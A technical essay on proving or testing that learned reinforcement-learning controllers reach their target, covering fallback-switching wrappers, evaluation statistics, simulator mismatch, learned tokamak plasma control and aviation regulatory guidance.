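Formal proofs about trained networks are limited to about a dozen state variables, so on a larger machine an engineer may have to use the learned policy without a proof. A second controller can provide the guarantee instead. Many machines already have a controller that reliably reaches the target, such as a hand-tuned position controller on a robot arm, and engineers train a network only because the old controller is slow or wastes energy. The old controller can serve as the fallback, with a rule that determines at each step which of the two moves the machine.

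### Why a safety monitor is not enough

Engineers have long used backup controllers to keep systems safe. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, an unverified controller runs the machine until a monitor predicts a loss of safety, and then a certified backup takes over. Shields reject or replace any action that would violate a formal safety specification. A predictive safety filter uses a model of the system to solve an optimisation problem at every step and adjusts the action accordingly. Recovery RL trains a separate critic to estimate the probability of a future violation, and a recovery policy acts whenever the estimate is too high.

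As Malaniya and colleagues point out, these methods mainly prevent violations of safety requirements and constraints. They don't make the system go anywhere.

Adapting such a monitor to arrival doesn't work either. A safety monitor can wait until the last moment at which the fallback can still avoid the danger, but arrival has no such moment. If the fallback can raise the rod from any state, it can still do so however long the learned policy has run, so a monitor that steps in only when arrival is about to become impossible would never step in.

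Frequent switching can also do harm by itself. Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, warn that arbitrary switching between two stabilising controllers need not stabilise the system. Suppose one controller takes the state $(a,b)$ to $(1.5b,\ 0.5a)$ and another to $(0.5b,\ 1.5a)$. Two steps of either controller multiply both variables by 0.75, so either one alone drives the state to zero. But if the controllers alternate, starting with the first, a run from $(0,1)$ goes to $(1.5,0)$ and then to $(0,2.25)$, more than doubling every two steps.

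### A limited budget of learned actions

Osinenko and colleagues' solution is to limit how often the learned policy can act. Their agent learns while it runs, and its critic $\hat Q$ estimates the cost still to come. At each step the agent searches for critic weights $w$ that satisfy

$$\hat Q^{w}(s_t,a_t) \le \hat Q^\dagger - \nu$$

where $\hat Q^\dagger$ is the last value it stored and $\nu$ is a fixed positive margin. The new value must also lie between two fixed functions of the distance to the target. If the search succeeds, the agent stores the new value and takes the action with the lowest estimated cost. Otherwise it keeps the old weights and the fallback acts. The stored value falls by at least $\nu$ each time and can't go below zero, so the search succeeds only finitely often. After that, the fallback acts alone.

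In simulation, the agent had to drive a wheeled robot about 1.4 metres to a target, past a spot with a high cost. The fallback took no account of the spot. Over 25 random seeds, the agent always reached the target, and its best runs went round the spot. With neither the constraints on the critic nor the fallback, the same learning scheme never reached the target. A planner that looked 15 steps ahead had a lower cost than the agent, but it needs a model of the robot, which the agent doesn't.

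A companion paper by Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning*, describes an agent that can take the learned action even when the critic fails the test, with a probability that shrinks at every step. On six simulated tasks, this agent learned much faster than standard algorithms, even though those had already been trained to match the fallback's return. Its guarantee is weak, however, because the system only has to come arbitrarily close to the target again and again, and may leave in between.

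### The wrapper's rule

Malaniya and colleagues' CALF-Wrapper, from November 2026, does no learning in operation. An engineer takes a policy and a critic from ordinary reinforcement learning, adds a fallback and keeps all three fixed. This critic estimates return, so a higher value is better. At the start of the run, the wrapper stores the critic's value at the starting state. Then, at each step $k$:

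1. If the state is in the target region, the fallback acts.
2. If it isn't, and the critic's present value exceeds the stored value by at least the margin $\nu$, the learned policy acts and the present value replaces the stored one.
3. If the critic's value falls short, the learned policy still acts with probability $p\lambda^k$, where $p$ is at most 1 and $\lambda$ is below 1. The stored value doesn't change.
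4. If that draw fails too, the fallback acts.

The table follows an invented run outside the target region, with $\nu = 1$, $p = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Step | Critic's value | Stored value | Chance of random acceptance | Random number | Which controller acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −300 | −300 | 0.8 | 0.35 | Learned policy, by chance |
| 1 | −296 | −300 | 0.4 | not needed | Learned policy, on the critic's value |
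| 2 | −295.5 | −296 | 0.2 | 0.60 | Fallback |
| 3 | −310 | −296 | 0.1 | 0.45 | Fallback |
| 4 | −294 | −296 | 0.05 | not needed | Learned policy, on the critic's value |

At step 2 the critic's value is the highest so far, but it doesn't exceed the stored value by the full margin. The decision takes less than 0.3 milliseconds on a graphics card and requires no model or optimisation.

### Why the learned policy eventually stops acting

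The proof counts how often the learned policy can act. Each acceptance on the critic's value raises the stored value by at least $\nu$. If the critic's output can't exceed some ceiling $\bar v$, the number of such acceptances is at most

$$\frac{\bar v - \hat v(s_0)}{\nu}$$

where $\hat v(s_0)$ is the critic's value at the start. A trained network may have no ceiling, so the wrapper clips its output. For the pendulum the ceiling is zero, because no reward is ever positive.

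Random acceptances stop too. Their expected number is at most $p + p\lambda + p\lambda^2 + \dots = p/(1-\lambda)$, and a count with a finite average is finite with probability 1. So with probability 1 there is a last learned action, after which the fallback acts alone. If the fallback reaches the target from every state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, it does so from the state in which the learned policy leaves the system, so the wrapper has the same guarantee.

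This argument holds even if the critic is inaccurate. The critic works as a counter that eventually runs out, and any function of the state with an upper bound would do as well. Despite the method's name, the critic isn't a Lyapunov function here, because a high stored value need not mean that the system is near its target. Experiments by Malaniya and colleagues fit this reading. When they added random noise of up to 200 times the margin to the critic, every run still reached the target. Only the return got worse, most clearly for a wheeled robot, whose average fell from 23 to −22.

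The counter can take a very long time to run out, though. The recommended margin for the pendulum is about 0.0155. If the critic's value at the start is −100, the learned policy can act on the critic's value up to 6,450 times, while a test run has only 200 steps. If the learned policy acts at most $m$ times, its actions split the run into at most $m+1$ stretches of fallback control. If the fallback needs $\ell$ uninterrupted steps to arrive, the system arrives by step $(m+1)\ell$ at the latest. With $\ell = 100$, which is five seconds, this deadline is about nine hours for the pendulum.

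A larger margin would shorten the deadline. When Malaniya and colleagues varied the margin without random acceptance, the pendulum's return began to fall only at about 256 times the recommended value. At 128 times, the same calculation gives a deadline of just over four minutes. In the other three tasks the return falls at smaller margins, and in two of them it clearly deteriorates from about 16 times the recommended value.

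### What happened in simulation

Besides the pendulum, the tests cover a cart that has to swing up a pole, an underwater vehicle that has to surface through an opening, and the wheeled robot. The underwater vehicle loses reward in a contaminated zone on its way up, and the robot earns a bonus for catching a moving treasure before it reaches its goal. For each task, Malaniya and colleagues took three checkpoints (saved copies of the policy and its critic) with low, middling and high returns. They ran every controller 100 times per checkpoint and checked whether the system had reached the target by the end of each run.

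They also compared six settings of the wrapper. "Conservative" has no random acceptance. The other five have $p = 1$ and a decay rate $\lambda$ at which random acceptance alone would give the learned policy a chosen share of the steps, from 10% for "Guarded" to 95% for "Almost Open". These are the results for the pendulum at its best checkpoint:

| Controller | Average return | Reached the target | Actions from the fallback |
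|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | −341 | 77% | 0% |
| Fallback alone | −373 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrapper, Conservative | −215 | 100% | 88% |
| Wrapper, Guarded | −203 | 100% | 85% |
| Wrapper, High (70%) | −274 | 92% | 67% |
| Wrapper, Almost Open | −306 | 84% | 60% |

The Guarded wrapper has a much higher return than either of the controllers it switches between. The learned policy supplies only 15% of its actions, about one and a half seconds of a ten-second run. That is probably enough to speed up the swing. The fallback then does the balancing, since it is always in control inside the target region.

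In the Guarded setting, all 1,200 runs across the four tasks and three checkpoints reached the target. The returns vary much more:

| Task | Fallback alone | Guarded, low checkpoint | Guarded, middle checkpoint | Guarded, high checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 | −376 | −258 | −203 |
| Cart-pole | −763 | −614 | −464 | −481 |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 | −1,889 | −1,293 | −498 |
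| Treasure robot | −30 | −116 | −8 | 33 |

With a poorly trained policy, the wrapper can earn a far lower return than the fallback alone. On the underwater vehicle this happened even in the Conservative setting, which had a return of −1,148 at the low checkpoint. Across all tasks and settings at the low checkpoints, the wrapper's return was significantly below the fallback's in 15 of 24 comparisons and above it in one. At the high checkpoints, it was above in 23 and below in none. The guarantee covers arrival but not return, so an engineer should measure whether the wrapper outperforms the fallback before using the wrapper.

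Beating both controllers at once is less common. At the high checkpoints, the improvement over both was statistically significant in 9 of the 24 comparisons, all on the pendulum and the underwater vehicle. The tests use one training run per task, so they don't show how much the results would change with another run.

The looser settings often miss the target, although the theorem covers them too. In the Almost Open setting for the pendulum, random acceptance would give the learned policy about 1,900 steps on average before dying out, but each run ends after 200. At the middle checkpoint, only 3% of those runs reached the target. The treasure robot is more worrying because an engineer who tuned the wrapper by return alone would choose the wrong setting. At the robot's best checkpoint, the High setting has a return of 34.0 and reaches the goal in 6% of runs, while Guarded has a return of 33.3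 and reaches it in all of them.

### Training the requirement in

Malaniya and colleagues also trained policies that need no fallback. Their training maximises return under the constraint that at most 5% of runs fail to reach the target. A Lagrangian method enforces this limit by subtracting a penalty for failure, raising the penalty's weight while failures exceed the limit and lowering it otherwise. The two versions, PPO-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian, build on the algorithms that produced the ordinary policies.

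| Task | Reached, low checkpoint | Reached, middle checkpoint | Reached, high checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Cart-pole | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| Underwater vehicle | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Treasure robot | 79% | 95% | 99% |

On the pendulum, including arrival in the training objective raised the arrival rate at the high checkpoint from 77% to 100% and the return from −341 to −274. A similar method hardly ever settled So and Fan's simulated F-16, but its constraint was on danger rather than on arrival, as it is here.

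The Guarded wrapper had a higher average return than the Lagrangian policies in all four tasks at the high checkpoints, but a lower one on the underwater vehicle and the treasure robot at the middle checkpoints. Its clearest advantage is early in training, when the Lagrangian policies often fail. For a fully trained policy, the observed arrival rates are almost the same, but the wrapper still has the advantage of a proof, since 100 successes in 100 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

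### Removing the fallback after training

The same switching rule can also help train a policy that later runs alone. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, start with the fallback in control most of the time and increase the learned policy's share roughly linearly. The fallback no longer acts after 2.7 million of the 3 million training steps.

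In tests on the underwater vehicle and the treasure robot, with ten training runs per algorithm, the method reached the target more often than ordinary training or residual reinforcement learning, in which a network learns a correction to the fallback's action. It did so throughout training and after the fallback was removed, although its arrival rate dipped slightly near the handover.

The proof that the fallback's guarantee carries over assumes an episode of unlimited length, and real training episodes are finite. Bolychev and colleagues therefore say that their theorem is not a guarantee and offer it as an explanation of the high arrival rates. For the finished policy they prove a different bound. Let $1-\varepsilon$ be the probability that a run with the fallback still available settles within a distance $d$ of the target, and let $\Delta$ be the expected greatest gap between such a run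 and one of the learned policy alone. For any extra tolerance $\delta$, the learned policy alone then settles within $d+\delta$ with probability at least

$$1-\varepsilon-\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the average gap is one centimetre, the learned policy settles within an extra 20 centimetres with probability at least 0.94.

The gap is a strict measure because it compares whole runs, not just their endpoints. If the fallback steers the vehicle through the contaminated zone and the learned policy goes round it, both arrive, but the gap is large and the bound may be useless. Letting the fallback act less often brings the two runs closer together but leaves it less time to correct mistakes before the episode ends, so $\varepsilon$ may rise.

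### What the fallback must be able to do

The wrapper's proof depends most heavily on the assumption that the fallback can recover from every state. This is reasonable for a simulated pendulum, because no push can damage the rod or carry it out of reach. The assumption fails for the doubling system when the action must stay between −1 and 1. There the fallback $u = -1.6x$, cut off at those limits, works only from states between −1 and 1. If the learned policy applies $u = 0.5$ even once at $x = 0.6$, the state jumps to 1.7. The fallback's full force then only slows the growth, so the state reaches 2.4 at the next step and never comes back.

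An aircraft in a spin or a robot on its back may be in the same situation. Even in simulation, the designer may have to plan for the states in which a learned policy leaves the system. For example, Malaniya and colleagues' cart-pole fallback brakes with full force whenever the cart is moving fast and well away from the centre.

A Simplex-style check could close this gap. If an engineer has certified a region from which the fallback reaches the target without leaving the region, the wrapper could accept a learned action only when the next state stays inside. In the example, with a certified region from −0.9 to 0.9, it would reject any action above −0.3 at $x = 0.6$. The learned policy would still act only finitely often, so every run starting inside the region would reach the target. If the region contained no forbidden states, the same check would also keep the system out of them. The check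 requires a model that predicts one step ahead and a certificate for the fallback. The fallback is usually much simpler than the network, so it is easier to certify. Malaniya and colleagues leave combining arrival with constraints, and testing on real machines, to future work.

Without such a check, the wrapper does not protect against danger. A run in which the pendulum smashes the glass shelf on its way up counts as a success, and the vehicle's fallback passes through the contaminated zone and still scores 100%. Malaniya and colleagues prove only a loose limit on how far the system may stray. For a distance $R$ and a run of $T$ steps, the probability that the system is ever further than $R$ from the target is at most $(T+1)\Delta/R$, where $\Delta$ is now their bound on the expected distance at any one time. For a run of 200 steps, this limit is informative only if $R$ is more than 201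 times $\Delta$.

The wrapper also doesn't automatically keep small deviations small. With $p = 1$, if the system starts outside the target region, however close, the learned policy always acts at the first step and may act many more times before the fallback takes over. An engineer can prevent this by having the fallback control a wider neighbourhood of the target. Malaniya and colleagues' theorem on settling times requires such a neighbourhood.

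On a machine that runs for months, the learned policy hardly ever acts once the stored value is near its ceiling and random acceptance has died out. If a gust then knocks the system away from its target, the fallback has to bring it back slowly. The operator can bring the learned policy back into use by resetting the stored value and the step count after each disturbance. But the proof then covers only the time since the last reset, and the system may never reach the target if disturbances come faster than it can settle.

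## What should be shown before a learned policy runs a safety-critical system?

A formal certificate or a fallback controller can guarantee that the system reaches its target region, but only under assumptions about the real machine, and many learned policies run without either. Engineers therefore need tests with or without such a guarantee. The strength of the evidence depends on what the tests measure, how many runs they include and how closely the test conditions match operation.

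### What the average return leaves out

Average return is a poor acceptance test even when the reward measures distance to the target. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a policy to keep a fusion plasma at the right height in its magnetic field. If $Z_t$ is the plasma's vertical displacement at step $t$, the reward is the reduction in displacement since the last step, $r_t = |Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t|$. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted rewards add up to

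$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t = |Z_0| - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}|Z_t| - \gamma^{T-1}|Z_T|$$

Discounting improves the objective here because with $\gamma = 1$ only the first and last positions would count, while a lower $\gamma$ also counts the positions in between. But a training run ends early if the plasma drifts five centimetres from the target, and such a run has the same return as one in which the plasma stays five centimetres away for ever. On the real machine, a plasma that drifts off can hit the wall and put severe loads on the structure.

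Another reward comes from Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*. Their simulated controller has to bring the plasma's stored energy and its safety factor, a measure related to magnetic stability, to chosen targets. The reward at each step is

$$r = \frac{2}{1+e^{k_W|e_W|}}\cdot\frac{2}{1+e^{k_q|e_q|}}$$

where $e_W$ and $e_q$ are the two errors. Each factor is 1 at zero error, and falls to 0.1 at an energy error of 200 megajoules or a safety-factor error of 2. Choi and colleagues count a target as met if both errors are within 5%. Suppose the targets are 300 megajoules and a safety factor of 3. A run that always stays just inside the tolerance earns 0.79 per step. A run that is exactly on target 80% of the time and 100 megajoules off for the rest earns 0.87, although it spends a fifth of its time far outside the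 tolerance.

### Measuring arrival and holding

Evaluations should therefore report the goal-reaching rate and settling time alongside the return. Xing and colleagues define settling time as the first moment, at or after 10 milliseconds into the run, when the error is at most 5 millimetres and stays within that limit for 20 milliseconds. In one simulated test, the plasma had to rise by 50 millimetres, stay there and come back within a quarter of a second. The test compared a learned policy, trained on a model of a different discharge (one pulse of the machine), with an LQR controller and a PID controller. PID is the standard industrial type, which responds to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

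| Controller | Settling time | Average error, later errors weighted more | Largest error | Coil voltage (RMS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 2.1 mm | 37.9 mm | 35.7 V |
| LQR | Never settled | 30.7 mm | 51.2 mm | 37.7 V |
| Learned policy | 10 ms | 4.5 mm | 36.8 mm | 24.4 V |
| LQR with accumulated error | 79 ms | 2.9 mm | 37.9 mm | 36.8 V |
| Learned policy with accumulated error | 19 ms | 1.0 mm | 36.8 mm | 30.3 V |

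By settling time alone, the plain learned policy is the best, since it settles at the earliest moment the definition allows. Its later errors are about twice those of PID, however. A run can satisfy the 20-millisecond rule and leave the band afterwards, so an engineer should also report the time outside the target region after first entry. If $k_1$ is the step of first entry and $\Delta t$ the length of a step, this is

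$$T_{\text{out}} = \Delta t \cdot \#\{\,k > k_1 : s_k \notin G\,\}$$

For the pendulum, $T_{\text{out}}$ would expose a rod that only drifts slowly over the top.

The largest error is almost the same for four of the five controllers, at about 37 millimetres, which suggests that it comes from the initial offset, before any controller could do much about it. The largest excursion after first entry would better measure how well each controller holds the plasma.

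Averages can also hide oscillation. If the stored energy swings 10% above and below its target, its mean may still equal the target. Choi and colleagues judge most runs by the mean over the last ten seconds. Where that could mislead, they also report the share of those ten seconds spent within tolerance and the largest deviation.

The engineer should count constraint violations separately and report the depth of the worst one, because good tracking elsewhere doesn't make up for a collision. The engineer should also report the worst starting states and what happened from them. Random tests are bad at finding these states. If a policy always fails from a set of states that makes up one part in 20,000 of the starting distribution, there is a 22% chance that 30,000 random runs never start there. Yet a start that is rare in tests may be common in use, like the pendulum's resting position at the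 bottom. An optimiser that searches for the start with the longest settling time is more likely to find such a set.

### How many successful runs are enough

If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, after $n$ runs without a failure:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

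After 100 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 if one of them fails. For the ten-second pendulum task, 30,000 runs amount to 83 hours, which is easy to simulate but slow on a real machine. Showing that a system fails at most once per million hours would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years on a single machine.

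The calculation assumes that the engineer fixed the policy before the tests. Suppose a team has 20 policies, each with a true failure rate of 3%. Any one of them has only a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one does is 62%. If the team then picks that one, its 100 successes don't support the 3% limit, and the team needs to test it again on new runs.

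The limit also applies only to the distribution of starting states and conditions in the tests. If some conditions are up to $M$ times as common in operation as in the tests, the failure rate can be up to $M$ times as high. For example, if gusts occur in 1 test run in 10,000 but in 1 real flight in 100, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in the tests can become 1 in 100 in flight.

To check coverage, an engineer can divide the operating conditions into cells and count the tests in each. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggests this as one way to judge whether a data set is complete. Dividing the conditions into many cells requires many tests. If 30,000 runs are spread evenly over 1,000 cells, each cell gets 30, so even with no failures the upper limit on the failure rate in any one cell is almost 10%.

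### When the machine differs from the simulator

Most of those runs have to take place in a simulator, and a small difference between simulator and machine can shrink the region of attraction or remove it. An invented example shows by how much. Let $x$ be a displacement in millimetres that doubles every 7 milliseconds without control, and let the action $u$ lie between −1 and 1:

$$\dot x = 100\,(x + 50u), \qquad u = -K\,\frac{x}{50}, \text{ cut off at } \pm1$$

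At full power the actuator can only just hold the system at 50 millimetres. A firm controller has $K=2$ and a gentle one has $K=1.1$. The table gives the largest starting displacement from which the system settles under each controller.

| Difference from the simulator | Firm, $K=2$ | Gentle, $K=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 mm | 50 mm |
| Displacements grow 20% faster | 42 mm | Fails from every start |
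| The sensor reads 5 mm too low | 50 mm, but it settles 10 mm off target | Fails from every start |
| Commands take effect 5 ms late | 30 mm | 28 mm |

In the simulator, both controllers succeed from every start within 50 millimetres, so their goal-reaching rates are identical. But the gentle controller is useless on a machine that is 20% less stable.

The displacement keeps growing until the first command arrives, so a delay of $\tau$ seconds shrinks the firm controller's region by a factor of $e^{-100\tau}$. Delay also makes a controller respond to an outdated state, so it may overcorrect. The firm controller never settles if the delay exceeds 6 milliseconds, while the gentle one tolerates up to 9.4. A firmer response protects against model errors but makes delay more dangerous, so an engineer has to test for both.

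Lowering the control rate has a similar effect. If the firm controller updates its action only every $h$ seconds, each update multiplies a small displacement by $2 - e^{100h}$. At 1,000 updates per second this factor is 0.89, so the displacement shrinks. At 80 per second it is −1.49, so every correction leaves a larger displacement on the other side. A trained network may fail in the same way if it updates less often than it did in training.

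Choi and colleagues build several such differences into their tests. The simulator randomly varies the plasma's properties and the applied actuator values in both training and testing. They then run the policy, without retraining, on two plants with different heat transport models, density settings and shares of heating power absorbed. They report that control remains robust when the physics model changes.

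In another test, Choi and colleagues add a constant error to the energy measurement. The policy adjusts the actuators to bring the measured value back to its target, as it should, but if the sensor reads 20 megajoules too low, the plasma ends up with 20 megajoules too much. They record the true value separately, which is easy in a simulator. On a real machine, an acceptance test needs a second, independent sensor, because a score based on the faulty one would not show the error.

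The simulator needs testing against the real machine. Xing and colleagues replayed two real discharges in theirs, using the same PID controller as on the machine. For one discharge, the simulator at first predicted large excursions or loss of control, although the real plasma had only oscillated. The simulation matched the real discharge better after they multiplied the simulated position signal by 2.3 and added realistic noise. They had to choose the correction separately for each discharge, so it may not work for a new one.

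### Learned controllers on fusion machines

Tokamaks, which confine hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field, provide some of the best-documented hardware tests of learned policies. The 2022 controller that adjusted magnetic coils ten thousand times a second ran on the TCV tokamak in Switzerland. Engineers have since run learned policies on at least two other tokamaks.

EXL-50U is a tokamak in China whose tall, narrow plasma is vertically unstable. Of 251 discharges, 38% ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical drift caused 77% of these disruptions. Xing and colleagues trained their policy with PPO to maximise the discounted return described above, without a Lyapunov function or an explicit stability requirement.

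On the machine, the policy controlled the vertical position only during a fixed period of each discharge, which was 200 milliseconds in the example described in detail. The usual control system controlled it before and after. This limits how long a bad policy can act, but unlike a safety monitor, a timer doesn't respond to danger.

The policy kept the plasma stable during these periods in more than ten discharges. For seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared the last 100 milliseconds under PID with the first 100 under the learned policy. The average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres for both, and the learned policy used less coil voltage every time.

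These results are good evidence that the policy can hold a plasma that is already under control. They are weaker evidence that it can regain control of one, since PID had always been controlling the plasma just before the policy took over. The comparison also covers only 0.7 seconds of learned control in total. In the discharge described in detail, the plasma current began to fall after the first 100 milliseconds, and under the same policy the plasma drifted from its target and oscillated more.

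Eleven successes in eleven attempts would put an upper limit of 24% on the failure rate, by the formula for runs without a failure. That is close to the rate in the earlier series, where vertical drift ended about 29% of discharges, but the 29% covers whole discharges rather than a fraction of a second.

The other machine is DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a policy that works directly from raw magnetic signals and fits into the existing control system. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) tackle the harder problem of controlling how temperature and rotation vary across the plasma. No physics simulator predicts this reliably, so they trained networks on about 16,000 past discharges to predict the plasma's behaviour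 and used those networks as the simulator. The policy again maximises a discounted reward. It never learned by trial and error on the machine, because that would have been too dangerous and expensive.

The measurements available during a discharge are noisier than the smooth reconstructions that physicists compute afterwards. Sonker and colleagues therefore trained another network to turn the reconstructions into realistic live signals, and gave the policy only those signals. They say their tests on DIII-D showed feasibility under challenging actuator conditions. That is a sensible claim for a first trial, but it is much weaker than a measured rate of how often the policy reaches its goal.

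### What regulators ask for

Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on learned components, and that guidance leaves the choice of training objective to the developer. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, asks applicants to state which loss function they chose and how it relates to the performance measures. Applicants must also set acceptable levels for robustness and stability. Stability here refers to how a model responds to perturbations, so a stable model doesn't by itself ensure that the aircraft reaches a target.

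EASA also asks for test data that are independent of the training data, and for a limit on how much worse a model may perform in operation than in development. One textbook limit depends on the VC dimension $d$, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. With $n$ training examples and confidence $1-\delta$, the gap in error rates is below

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2n/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

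For $d = 10{,}000$ and a million examples, this limit is 23 percentage points, which is too large to be useful in a safety case. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks and points instead to limits based on a large separate test set. A limit calculated from the number of runs without a failure is of this kind.

Issue 02 does not accept systems that keep learning in operation. This would exclude the controllers whose critic adapts during the run, even those with a proof of convergence.

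Guidance specific to reinforcement learning is still at an early stage. EASA (2026) extended the Concept Paper to reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until August 2026. In November 2025, EASA separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI under the EU's AI Act. These cover other kinds of learning first, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, was still drafting its machine learning standard in November 2026. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) gives 31 December as the target publication date for that standard.

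In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions to put to applicants about where the system is meant to operate, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and how the operator will notice if performance deteriorates after deployment. An engineer could answer all of them whatever objective the policy was trained on.

Testing alone won't satisfy EASA's objectives, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), because no finite set of tests can cover every input. One alternative is formal verification, which researchers have used to prove ten properties of early neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Another is to leave the network unproven and guard it during operation. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes how to do this, mainly for drones, with a monitor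 and a backup like those of the Simplex architecture. The guard, but not the function it guards, has to meet the level of assurance the safety assessment requires, and developers can later update that function with little new certification work.

The guard's own delay also matters, and ASTM gives an example of a timing requirement. In the invented example above, if switching to the backup takes 5 milliseconds, the monitor has to act at 30 millimetres instead of 50.

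A safety monitor doesn't ensure that the system reaches its target region, so developers who need to show that it will can include that claim in the safety argument. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents a step-by-step method for building safety arguments, with the example of a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without a collision.

### The case for ordinary rewards and thorough testing

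Some engineers would say that ordinary rewards and enough testing have worked well so far, and the fusion results support this view. The policies on EXL-50U and DIII-D maximise a discounted return, and they performed well enough that operators let them control real plasmas.

Existing controllers often have no proof either, so it would be odd to require one for the learned policies that would replace them. PID is still the standard for vertical control on most tokamaks, and engineers commonly tune it by trial and error. On EXL-50U, it often leaves oscillations of about five centimetres in one common plasma shape.

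A proof may also be weak evidence of how the real machine will behave. In Xing and colleagues' simulated comparison, LQR was the only controller whose design theory guarantees stability, yet it was the only one that never settled. The guarantee applied to a model with two state variables, while the full model has 386, and the problem only appeared in testing. The learned policy had no guarantee, but it had trained on the full model and settled at once. LQR settled once the accumulated error was added, so the fault lay in its design rather than in the use of theory.

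This record comes from laboratories, where the usual control system is ready to take over and a failed run often means losing only one discharge. On a machine that already loses 38% of its discharges, a policy that failed in 5% of them could be a great improvement, and about 60 discharges without a failure would be enough to show a rate that low. An airliner's autopilot would need a failure rate many thousands of times lower, which no test programme on real aircraft could show by counting successful flights.
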